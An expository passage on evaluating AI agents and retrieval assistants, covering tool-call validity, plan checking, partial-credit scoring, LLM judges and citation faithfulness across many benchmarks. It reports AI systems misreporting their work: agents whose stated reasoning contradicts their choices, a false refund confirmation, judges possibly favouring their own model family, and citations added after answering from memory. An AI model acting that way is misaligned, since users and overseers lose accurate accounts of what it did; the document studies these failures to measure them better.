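A mistaken tool call in a sandbox often does very little harm. Rezaeian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to delete a contact by using a phone number where the tool expects the contact's ID. The sandbox finds no such ID and changes nothing. The agent then looks up the correct ID and deletes the contact, so the mistake wastes one call and some time.

The same mistake can do more harm in a live system. Repeated bad requests might lock an account or alert staff. A failure late in the run can also leave a job half done, for example if the refund goes through but the confirmation fails. Rezaeian and colleagues point out that the first error's position in the sequence affects both the harm it does and the chance of recovery, especially where calls trigger outside transactions or change stored data.

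A tool may also accept a wrong call. In the detour run, the tool rejected order 1128 only because the test database has no such order. In a real shop, 1128 probably belongs to another customer, so the eligibility check would return an answer about the wrong purchase, and the call would count as valid in the executability score. If the agent made the same typing error in the payment, it could refund a stranger. Rejected calls in a sandbox can therefore be a sign of wrong calls that a live system would accept.

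The opposite error is to treat every rejection as serious. An agent that tries a harmless lookup, reads the error message and corrects itself can no longer count toward TER, however well it does afterwards. In their own benchmark, Vaghasiya and colleagues record completion on the first attempt separately from completion after a repair.

### Does checking the plan always help?

The benefit did not carry over to every test. On ToolSandbox, a test with a simulated user and stored data, checking GPT-5.4's plan raised TER from 0.48 to 0.94, but final success fell from 0.69 to 0.63. The confidence intervals for success overlap, so the drop could be due to chance.

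On 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, the latest version of the customer-service benchmark, both methods had a TER of 0.93. Success was 0.46 with the checked plan and 0.51 without the check, and the intervals again overlapped. In a separate comparison where both methods started from the same plan, checking it with GPT-5.4 changed TER by only 0.006 and added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan may go out of date as the customer supplies new information, but they did not test this explanation. Most runs were also error-free without a check, which left little to improve.

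The experiments ran each task once per method, so they don't show how much the results vary between attempts. The metrics also require an environment with explicit rules about which calls are valid. Such an environment is harder to set up for an agent that clicks through websites.

### Steps, tokens, time and redundant calls

Evaluators can directly count the steps, tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and minutes a run takes. Google's service reports response time by default. To measure waste, evaluators also need some idea of which steps were necessary. Roitman's ratio uses the shortest successful run as the standard.

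*BADGER* instead pairs the tools in the run with those in the reference and counts the rest as excess:

excess score = 1 − unmatched calls / all calls

The detour run has two unmatched calls out of six, so it scores 0.67. This score equals precision on tool names. The metric is meant to find agents that repeatedly call a retrieval tool with the same input. A tester can also find these agents without a reference by counting identical calls with no change in between.

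A call can also be redundant when it is related to the question but does not help answer it. In an example from He and colleagues, a model answering a question about an airport in Zurich also fetched a list of all the world's airport codes. Some calls that look redundant are sensible precautions. In one example in *Beyond the Final Answer*, GPT-4.1 had already found the name of a café but made another call to be careful, which lowered its efficiency score. Whether that call was wasteful depends on how often the first answer is wrong.

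### Are longer runs worse?

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared length with success on 51 demanding tasks. Each agent got a research paper, its code and a new cloud computer, and had to install everything needed to run one of the paper's experiments. A hidden test then ran a short version of the experiment. All five models used the same scaffold, OpenHands. The last column below divides each model's average tokens per task by its success rate.

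| Model | Success | Steps per task | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved run | Tokens per failed run | All tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 44.5 | 2.15M | 1.63M | 2.69M | 4.2M |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 58.7 | 2.11M | 1.84M | 2.36M | 4.5M |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 57.8 | 2.55M | 1.49M | 2.94M | 9.3M |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 15.2 | 0.75M | 0.42M | 0.80M | 6.4M |
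| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 21.7 | 0.65M | 0.45M | 0.66M | 8.3M |

Longer trajectories did not predict success across models. DeepSeek and Gemini took almost the same number of steps, but DeepSeek solved far more tasks. The two models with the fewest steps succeeded least, often because they stopped too early, so short runs did not indicate efficiency either. GPT-5.4-Mini used the fewest tokens per task but about twice as many per success as GPT-5.3-Codex. Tokens from different models also differ in price and in how much text they hold, so a buyer would need to compare cost per success.

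Within each model, failed runs used more tokens than successful ones. A hard task can make a run both longer and more likely to fail, so this doesn't show that length caused the failures. *Beyond the Final Answer* proposes limiting the tokens of small models to improve them, because models that used more turns and tokens on GTA tended to be less accurate. This inference has the same problem, and the paper did not test the proposal.

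The measured length of a sequence also depends on the unit counted. Grok issued only about 10 commands per task, but those commands chained together 115 separate parts. Gemini rarely set a time limit for its commands, so the scaffold often stopped waiting before a command had finished, and the agent needed extra steps to continue. Some of the difference in length therefore came from how the models used OpenHands.

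How an agent responded to a failed command was more informative than how many steps it took. Agents read the logs or changed the command after 52.9% of failed commands in successful runs and 36.3% in failed runs. They waited or repeated themselves after 41.0% in successful runs and 56.9% in failed runs. These percentages are rough, because Wang and colleagues sorted the responses by keywords and counted the scaffold's interrupted waits as repetition. The pattern still supports measuring something like TRACE's adaptivity alongside the number of steps.

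Recall gives an agent partial credit for an unfinished task, but only for calls that match the reference. Subgoal scores instead measure progress by checking intermediate conditions. For the methods that score the calls themselves, the main trade-offs are:

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | What it wrongly penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference match | expected calls, ideally with alternatives | missing or extra calls, wrong arguments | valid paths that the tester did not list |
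| Order rules | a list of steps that must precede others | a payment before its eligibility check | valid exceptions that the rules omit |
| TRACE | an LLM judge and the full tool results | unneeded evidence, unsupported reasoning, poor responses to failed tools | compulsory checks, sensible double-checks, true facts from memory |
| Executability | explicit tool rules and an environment that can replay calls | invalid calls, how early they occur, recovery | harmless errors that the agent fixes at once |
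| Cost and length | counts of steps, tokens and time | slow, expensive or repetitive runs | careful work on hard tasks |

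## How can plans and partial progress be scored?

Reference matches and executability scores grade calls that an agent has already made. If the agent writes a plan first, an evaluator can also grade the plan, in four ways:

- Validity: every step is possible when its turn comes, and the last step leaves the goal achieved.
- Constraint satisfaction: the plan respects limits such as a budget.
- Cost: how the plan compares with the cheapest valid one.
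- Adherence: whether the agent then did what it had planned.

A travel itinerary is a plan, but its score is outcome-level because the itinerary is the agent's final response. If a refund agent writes a plan before it calls the payment tool, the score for that plan is process-level. The first three checks work the same way for both.

### Checking a plan step by step

Researchers in automated planning describe a situation as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which add or delete facts. For the kettle shop, the tester might write:

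| Action | Preconditions | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| find | order number known | price known |
| check | order number known | eligibility confirmed |
| pay | price known, eligibility confirmed | refund paid |
| confirm | refund paid | email sent |

A plan validator is a program that simulates the plan. It starts with the facts that hold at the outset and tests whether they include the first step's preconditions. If they do, it updates the facts and moves on:

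new facts = old facts − facts the step deletes + facts the step adds

The plan is valid if every step passes this test and the final facts include the goal, here "refund paid" and "email sent".

Suppose the agent plans to find, pay, check and confirm. After the find step, the validator has recorded two facts, "order number known" and "price known". The pay step also needs "eligibility confirmed", so the validator rejects the plan and reports the step and the missing fact. Swapping the pay and check steps fixes the plan. The sequence "check, find, pay, confirm" is also valid, and the tester did not have to list it. The validator can therefore distinguish the harmless change of order from the forbidden one, which none of the five reference scores could do.

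The verdict is reliable only if the tester's table is correct. The shop's real payment tool works without an eligibility check, so a table copied from the tool's behaviour would omit that precondition, and the faulty plan would pass. The table also assumes that the order will pass the check. If it doesn't, the agent needs a second branch or a new plan.

### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) used this method to test language models. Its main domain is Blocksworld, in which a single hand stacks coloured blocks on a table. The prompt contains a description of the permitted moves in English, one solved problem and a new problem to solve. Code translates the model's plan into formal steps, and a validator simulates them.

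In one problem, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The reference plan takes four steps: lift yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4's plan took six because it first moved the red block to the table. The validator accepted this plan, although it would have failed an exact comparison with the reference. If every step has the same cost, the plan's cost score is 4/6, or 0.67. *PlanBench* has a separate cost test, which a plan passes only if its cost is the lowest possible.

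In the first *PlanBench* results, GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems and InstructGPT-3 for 6.8%. These results are now outdated. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains and checked every plan with the validator VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The best conventional planning program solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Some of the new Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks, while those in *PlanBench* have at most five. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. Conventional planners still do clearly better when the plan must be the shortest possible.

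Results on *PlanBench* itself are less consistent. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested two recent models on four of its problem sets. Gemini-3-flash scored between 97% and 99%, but GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49%. With an external planner and validator, GPT-5.4 scored 90% on one set and 100% on the other three. Its low scores without them are hard to reconcile with GPT-5's success on much larger problems. The models' settings may have differed, and the grading did. La Malfa and colleagues had an LLM judge compare each plan with a reference answer, and such a judge may reject a valid plan that differs from the reference, like GPT-4's six steps.

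### TravelPlanner: one constraint at a time, or all together

Many plans have to meet a list of conditions rather than reach a single goal state. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on planning trips of three, five or seven days, using six tools that search flights, hotels, restaurants and the like. The agent writes its itinerary in ordinary prose, and a language model extracts the details for code to check. The code checks each itinerary against eight commonsense constraints, such as not inventing a hotel or visiting the same attraction twice, and against the "hard" constraints in the request, such as the budget or a ban on flying. Each request includes only some of the five kinds of hard constraint.

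Xie and colleagues score the constraints in two ways:

micro pass rate = constraints passed in all plans / constraints that apply in all plans

macro pass rate = plans that pass every constraint / all plans

If one plan passes all eight commonsense constraints and another passes seven, the micro rate is 15/16, or 94%, and the macro rate is 50%. The final pass rate is even stricter, because a plan must meet every commonsense and hard constraint. With two hard constraints added to the eight commonsense ones, a plan must meet ten. An agent that meets each of them 90% of the time, independently, would produce a fully correct plan 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

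These are scores in percent on the 1,000 test requests. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained the model in the last row specifically for this task.

| System | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, searching for itself | 63.3 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
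| GPT-4-Turbo, given the information | 80.6 | 15.2 | 44.3 | 23.1 | 4.4 |
| Trained 7B model (2026) | 96.9 | 87.4 | 78.7 | 66.5 | 62.8 |

Developers need the individual scores to improve the final score in the last column, which is the one a traveller would care about. When GPT-4-Turbo had all the information, it never repeated an attraction and almost always chose a sensible route between cities. But it met the hotels' minimum-stay rules in only 29% to 37% of plans, depending on the difficulty. A plan that breaks these rules cannot pass, so better routes would have raised the final score very little.

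General-purpose models still do poorly on the task without a scaffold. Wu and colleagues report that Kimi-K2.5 scores below 15%. A good scaffold can make up for a weak model. *TriFlow* (2025) reports a final pass rate of 91.1% on the 180 validation requests using GPT-4o, an older model, in a system that revises each itinerary up to eight times.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 533 solvable trips and 267 impossible ones, which an agent should refuse, giving the right reason. The best of 15 agents, based on GPT-5.6, met every constraint on 46.2% of the solvable trips, and the median agent did so on 6.6%. The GPT-5.6 agent met each of eight kinds of constraint at least 86.7% of the time. The ninth kind covers needs that the traveller implies but does not state, such as the hotel facilities a family with children requires, and the agent met it in only 46.3% of the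 cases where it applied.

*TREK* grades answers entirely with code, and every task has a reference answer that scores 100%. A good trip might still score lower, because the test uses a fixed table of the facilities each type of traveller needs, and a real family might be happy without one of the facilities listed for families.

### Did the agent follow its plan?

A simple way to measure adherence is to use the agent's own plan as the reference trajectory. Recall is then the share of planned steps the agent took. If the refund agent planned to find, check, pay and confirm but skipped the check, its recall is 3/4.

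Xie and colleagues describe a looser mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its choices. Some GPT-4-Turbo agents wrote that they had to keep the cost down, then picked options seemingly at random, including expensive ones. These examples come from a few case studies, so they don't show how often agents do this.

High adherence isn't always good. If the eligibility check comes back negative, the agent should abandon the payment it had planned, and its recall will drop to 1/2 or lower. An evaluator therefore has to look at what the agent learned before it changed course. Adherence is most useful in combination with validity, because together they narrow down where a failed run went wrong:

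| | Agent followed the plan | Agent departed from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | look for a tool failure or a false assumption about the world | fix the execution, for example by having the harness block steps out of order |
| Invalid plan | fix the planning, for example by adding the missing rule to the prompt | check whether the agent noticed the fault and made a poor repair |

### When does a plan need its own score?

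If people approve the plan before the agent acts, they have no result to check. A validator can check routine details, such as whether the preconditions for each step in a long plan are met, and leave the reviewer to judge whether the goal is right. Adherence to the plan then matters more than usual, because the approval covers only the steps the reviewer saw.

Another reason to check a plan before the agent acts is that the agent cannot undo some steps. The shop can try to recover a mistaken refund, but it can't unsend an email. Checking the plan takes some computation and adds delay, though, and Rezaeian and colleagues found that it does not always reduce invalid tool calls.

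A plan score also helps a developer decide whether to repair the planning or the rest of the system. *TravelPlanner* tested GPT-4-Turbo in two settings. When the model had to search for information itself, its final pass rate was 0.6%. Search was one weakness, because the agents recorded far fewer flights than the reference plans required. But when the model was given the information, its pass rate rose only to 4.4%, so most of the remaining work was in the planning.

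Outside these situations, a separate plan score is often unnecessary. An agent that fixes code in a sandbox can start with a poor plan, discover the problem and revise the plan with little extra work. Tests on the finished code show whether it succeeded. Many agents also never write a complete plan, and requiring one just for the evaluation would change the system being tested.

### Partial credit on long tasks

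Suppose a task has ten subgoals, each of which depends on the one before. One agent fails at the first and another at the ninth. A pass-or-fail score gives both of them zero. *AgentBoard* (2024), a benchmark of nine text-based environments, introduced a "progress rate" to make such differences visible. In its simplest form, a progress score is:

progress = subgoals completed / all subgoals

The first agent gets 0 and the second gets 0.8.

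Progress scores can also reduce the number of runs needed to compare agents. Suppose a task has ten equally hard subgoals and a run ends at the first failure. An agent that completes each subgoal with a probability of 60% finishes the task in 0.6% of runs and completes 1.5 subgoals on average. At 70%, these figures rise to 2.8% and 2.3. If the grader makes no mistakes, a tester would need about four times as many runs to separate the two agents equally well by pass rate as by average subgoals completed.

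### OSWorld-Pro

NVIDIA released the largest recent test of this kind, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in September 2026. It gives agents 305 tasks on Linux computers, which they operate through screenshots, clicks and typing. In one task, agents must produce a quarterly business review consisting of a spreadsheet with a chart, a report with a table of contents, and a presentation that reuses the chart.

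A language model divided the tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and people corrected them. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks whose subgoals depend on each other. Annotators then labeled every step in a set of existing trajectories, recording which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours.

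Some subgoals turned out to be impossible, for example because a menu lacked the option the agent was supposed to select. Wang and colleagues left them in to see how agents would react. The main score is the share of tasks in which an agent completed every feasible subgoal, so it gives no partial credit. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, an older benchmark that checks the end state. The new tasks differ from OSWorld's and use more applications, so the gap does not show that process-level grading is stricter.

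For the table below, an LLM judge labeled a step useful if it made progress toward a feasible subgoal. All columns except the last are percentages.

| Model | Tasks fully done | Subgoals done | Useful clicks | Useful keyboard steps | Useful drags and moves | Steps spent per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 74.3 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 44.9 | 39.8 |
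| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 85.6 | 89.0 | 92.9 | 73.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 93.1 | 86.9 | 73.7 | 66.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 53.9 | 22.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 58.0 | 41.9 | 54.8 | 38.7 | 20.2 |
| Minimax M3 | 28.9 | 52.5 | 39.0 | 78.2 | 24.2 | 80.7 |

The top four are too close to rank on full completion, since the two points between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 amount to about six tasks. They differ more in how much of a failed task they complete. GPT-5.6 Sol completed many more subgoals than Opus 5 but slightly fewer whole tasks. If all tasks had the same number of subgoals, Opus 5 would have missed about 59% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed (14.4/24.3), and GPT-5.6 Sol about 27% (6.9/25.2). So when GPT-5.6 Sol fails a task, it tends to leave it mostly finished, which is better if a person can complete the work but worse if nobody notices that part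 of it is missing.

The columns on actions suggest what a developer might fix. Minimax M3 often missed its click targets, such as the button that closes a window, but was much better at typing. It also spent about 81 steps on each infeasible subgoal before moving on or running out of steps, compared with fewer than ten for Opus 5. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A check of the finished files would not reveal this.

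### Can a language model judge progress?

People labelled only the existing trajectories, and an LLM judge graded the new runs. To choose the judge, Wang and colleagues compared several models with the human labels. The best overall was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, which received the whole trajectory, with up to hundreds of screenshots, in a single request. For comparison, a second person labelled the same steps independently. The scores are macro-F1, with "yes" and "no" labels weighted equally:

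| Question about each step | LLM judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was it aimed at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Was that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge nearly matched people on completion but did much worse on feasibility and progress. It overestimated feasibility, labelling 5.1% of cases infeasible, while people labelled 15.3% infeasible. More reasoning did not help with feasibility. The same model scored 67.5 on feasibility with reasoning switched off, though its completion score dropped to 67.8.

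Wang and colleagues suggest that these two questions are more subjective. An option that seems to be missing may be hidden in a submenu, and an edit that adds a function but also a bug may or may not count as progress. People agreed with each other slightly less on these questions, but they disagreed with the judge much more than with each other.

This affects the headline score less than the benchmark's other results, because that score uses human labels for feasibility and the judge only for completion, which it judges well. Small errors still add up when a task must pass on every subgoal. The judge's final verdict was right for 94.1% of subgoals. If its errors were independent, about 42% of tasks with nine subgoals would contain at least one wrong verdict (1 − 0.941⁹). The true figure should be lower because errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, but a difference of two or three points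 between models still means little.

The analysis of clicks and typing depends on the judge's labels for progress, which are weaker. Grading error is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 39% versus 92% for useful clicks, especially since Wang and colleagues also found the missed clicks in the trajectories. Smaller gaps need to be checked by hand.

GPT-5.6 Sol may also favour its own family when scoring. Wang and colleagues are reassured that it ranked four other models above itself on full completion, but the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places on the share of subgoals completed. Human labels for a sample of their runs would help to show whether those places reflect ability or bias in the scoring.

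### What is half a task worth?

A progress score depends on how someone divided the task into subgoals. In run C of the kettle shop example, the refund payment failed but the agent still sent the confirmation, so the customer received a false email and no money. With one subgoal for each of the four steps, the agent completed three and scores 75%. With only two subgoals, a refund and an email, the same run scores 50%, or zero if the email counts only after a successful refund.

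Equal weights cause a similar problem in larger tasks. In the business review, adding an agenda slide counts as much as creating the whole workbook of revenue and expenses. The subgoals also specify an application for each part, so an agent that uses another valid method, such as building the workbook with a script, may score lower.

An agent may also undo a subgoal it has completed. *OSWorld-Pro* counts a subgoal as completed if any step completed it, so an agent that makes a chart and later deletes it keeps the credit. This is reasonable for measuring what the agent can do, but a user needs the chart to exist at the end. Many of these subgoals leave evidence in the final files, so code could count the slides or look for the chart without using the trajectory. Partial credit based on the final files is an outcome-level metric, and it usually takes less work and is less prone to error.

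Even an accurate progress score may not reflect how much the partial work is worth to the user. Converting 50 of 100 files may save half the work, but booking flights without a hotel is worth much less than half of a fully booked trip. An agent that deletes old records and then fails to create the new ones leaves the user worse off than if it had done nothing. When deciding whether to use an agent, it is therefore safer to rely on the share of tasks it fully completes, unless someone has established what unfinished work is worth.

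Developers also use partial credit as a training reward, so its flaws can affect what the model learns. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7B model on travel planning with different rewards. A detailed reward for individual constraints, joint scores and full success gave a final pass rate of 62.8%, against 60.9% for a reward that counted only full success. The difference could be due to chance. On seven sets of unrelated search questions, however, the model trained with the detailed reward averaged 36.7%, down from 41.9% before this training stage. With a coarser reward for meeting all the constraints of one kind, the model scored 58.9% on travel planning and 42.9% on the search questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the most detailed reward made the model fit the travel test too closely.

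## When does a retrieval-based assistant need more than a check of its answer?

A retrieval-based assistant fetches documents once and then answers from them, so its only intermediate product is the set of passages it retrieved. (Agents that search repeatedly are covered under "What do the trajectories of search agents show that their answers do not?") Suppose the kettle shop adds such an assistant to its help centre, and a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle. The assistant replies "30 days". A tester with an answer key can mark the reply right or wrong without looking at the passages.

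### Four stages and their metrics

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGTrace*, describe a pipeline of indexing, retrieval and generation. Many systems add a reranker before the generator.

- Indexing turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A tester can check whether splitting the documents has kept the facts needed for each answer together in one passage.
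- Retrieval compares the question's embedding with those of the passages and returns the closest k. The usual metrics are recall and precision.
- Reranking uses a second model to reorder these passages and forwards the best ones. Reciprocal rank and nDCG measure the order, and a drop in recall shows that the reranker discarded something useful.
- For generation, the metrics include groundedness, answer relevance and citation support.

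The retrieval metrics have simple definitions:

recall@k = relevant passages in the top k / all relevant passages in the collection

precision@k = relevant passages in the top k / k

reciprocal rank = 1 / position of the first relevant passage

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes every position into account. It adds up the relevance of the passages, with less credit for lower positions, and divides by the total for the best possible order:

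DCG@k = sum over positions i from 1 to k of (relevance of passage i / log₂(i + 1))

nDCG@k = DCG@k / DCG@k of the best order

Suppose two passages in the help centre are relevant to the question about returns. The retriever ranks them second and fifth, and the reranker moves them to first and second.

| | Before reranking | After reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision@3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
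| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

If the generator reads only three passages, the reranker has supplied evidence that would otherwise be missing. If it reads all five, recall is 1 with or without reranking, and the order matters less.

Retrieval scores can differ even when answer accuracy is the same. In their AuditKIT paper, *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) gave the same generator passages from two retrievers. The generator got two of six answers exactly right with each retriever, but recall@3 was 0.750 for one and 0.583 for the other. Six questions are far too few to rank the retrievers, so this result only illustrates the point.

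For the generator, the central metric is groundedness:

groundedness = statements that the retrieved passages support / all statements in the answer

If the assistant replies "You have 30 days, and return shipping is free" and the passages support only the first statement, groundedness is 0.5. Answer relevance measures whether the reply addresses the question, and citation support measures whether a cited passage backs the statement it accompanies. A reply can score well on one metric and badly on another. Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-TESTER*, note that a reply can be relevant but ungrounded, or grounded but incomplete.

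Answer relevance needs only the question and the reply, so it is an outcome-level metric. Groundedness is a process-level metric because it compares the answer with retrieved passages, which the customer usually never sees. A team that reports groundedness is therefore already using more than the output. Ragas, an early tool, helped establish this kind of scoring without an answer key, and RAGChecker, another early tool, relied on an LLM judge.

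### Correct answers and supported answers

Correctness and groundedness can come apart in both directions. Suppose the shop's current policy allows returns for 30 days:

| | Retrieved passages support the answer | Retrieved passages do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "30 days", from the current policy | "30 days", a guess based on what other shops do |
| Wrong | "14 days", from last year's policy | "60 days", invented or misread |

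Checking replies against the answer key distinguishes the rows, and checking whether they are grounded distinguishes the columns. Both checks are needed because a groundedness check alone would pass the wrong reply "14 days", and an answer check alone would pass the lucky guess, which is not grounded.

### One hundred questions before and after a policy change

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the retriever finds the evidence for 70, and the assistant answers 63 of these correctly. It also answers 12 of the other 30 correctly from the model's memory. Suppose the shop that runs the assistant then rewrites its policies so that the correct answer to every question changes, and updates the index. The retriever still finds the evidence for 70 questions, and the generator uses that evidence just as well as before.

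| | Questions | Correct before the change | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| Evidence not found | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 63 |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 63% although no component has become worse. If a share c of the answers changes, spread evenly over the questions, the expected accuracy is 75 − 12c percent. The first test did not reveal this risk because the 12 answers from memory looked the same as the 63 based on documents.

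Even 63% may be optimistic, because a model can ignore a passage it was given. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured this in six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They took a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, it had answered from memory.

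This happened for 1.2% of claims in the smallest model and 15.7% in the worst, Llama 3.1 8B. At those rates, the shop's accuracy after the policy change would be about 53% to 62%. But the rates depend on the size of the edit. For one 7B model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The study also covers only small models and answers that contain a number.

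### Could the model already know the answer?

A retrieval-based assistant needs more than a check of its answer when the questions concern public facts, because the model may answer them from memory. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) tested an assistant on 59 questions about US guidelines for preventive care, using 11 guideline documents. The generator, Llama 3.1 8B, read three passages per question. It answered 42 questions correctly (71%), but the retriever found the evidence for only 34 (57.6%). So at least eight of the correct answers, about a fifth, were given without retrieved evidence. The same model answered 35% of the questions correctly with no documents, so some of those eight answers probably came from memory.

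Sivakumar and colleagues also classify 33.9% of the responses as "lucky guesses", meaning that the retriever missed the answer but an LLM judge still rated the response as faithful to the passages. The response didn't have to be correct, so 33.9% is not the share of correct answers without evidence. Another 49.2% of responses made good use of the evidence. If both groups were entirely correct, accuracy would be 83.1% instead of 71%.

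The estimate of at least eight is safer, though it also depends on software that searched each passage for the expected answer or something similar, and could miss an answer stated in very different words. The judge's average faithfulness score was 0.84, even though the evidence was missing for 42% of the questions. An answer can follow the wrong passage closely, so high groundedness does not show that the retriever found the right one.

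A tester can often screen out questions that a model can answer from memory, and this requires checking only the model's answers. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) proposes that models should have low accuracy on a valid test without documents and much higher accuracy with the right ones. *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory, had three models attempt 1,604 questions without documents and removed the 190 (11.8%) that several models already knew.

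Testing a model without documents shows which answers it can produce on its own, but not whether it uses those answers when it has documents. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, one 7B model could produce 220 of the values without any documents, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those 220 cases. A high score without documents is therefore a reason to investigate, and editing the documents is the better test of whether the assistant follows them.

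### Do the documents change, or are they private?

When an assistant's documents change, an old test result becomes a poor guide to its future accuracy. Tests with clean documents can also hide differences between models. *RAGStress* (2026) gave five models 700 multiple-choice questions with clean and corrupted documents. Clean documents reduced a 44-point gap in the models' accuracy to 1.4 points. Corruptions that affected the meaning of the passages overturned 25% to 72% of the answers that had been correct with clean documents. One model was 45 points less robust than another even though it knew more, scoring 4.5 points higher without documents.

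*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that telling small models to abstain when in doubt fails when a retrieved passage contains a plausible wrong answer. A groundedness check doesn't catch outdated information either, since an answer that repeats an outdated passage is fully grounded. The tester needs to know which version of a document the assistant retrieved. AuditKIT includes a coded check that every retrieved document was current on the date of the decision.

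A shop that changes its policies twice a year can update the answer key and rerun the test each time. If its articles change daily, the key will often be out of date, and checking document versions becomes more useful.

When an assistant retrieves from private documents, such as a company's unpublished contracts, an answer check is more informative because the model can't have memorised them. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, used questions about specific details that the model was unlikely to know, and attributed only 4 of 832 errors to its reliance on its own knowledge. But someone has to write the answer key from the private documents, and no key exists for the questions that staff ask every day. A grader can't look up those answers in public sources, so the practical option is to compare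 each answer with the retrieved passages.

### Do users rely on the citations?

If a lawyer or doctor will act on an answer because it cites a source, a tester should check the source too. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model might state that Berlin is the capital of Germany based on its training, then cite a passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.

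A reader who finds the statement in the cited document may not care how the model arrived at it, so citation support is enough for them. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict the assistant's behaviour, because an answer that never depended on the document won't change when the document does.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+ for post-rationalisation by taking a short phrase from its answer, adding it to another passage and asking the question again. The model cited the altered passage in up to 57% of cases. The paper describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure is how often the model cited the altered passage, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The experiment also had no control runs without the planted phrase.

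Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control by comparing a model's citations with and without words planted in a passage. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead. Such planted words moved 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of citations on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The model had not cited those passages for those statements without the planted words, so the planting caused the whole effect.

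The control mattered most in a version that planted the words in a passage the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited this passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers, but it cited the passage every time without the planted words. The high rate therefore came from the choice of passage, and would have been misleading without the control. Recall measured without clean parent runs is misleading in the same way.

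Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but their experiment more directly shows that four matching words can move that many citations. The model may have treated the planted words as weak evidence, which would be poor reading but would not mean it had chosen the answer beforehand. Three agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better, so better accuracy does not imply more faithful citations.

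Abbas and colleagues' edits give more direct evidence about memory. In their four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims based on the passages. After the edit, no cited passage could contain the claimed value. An entailment model, a small classifier that judges whether one text supports another, still did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory.

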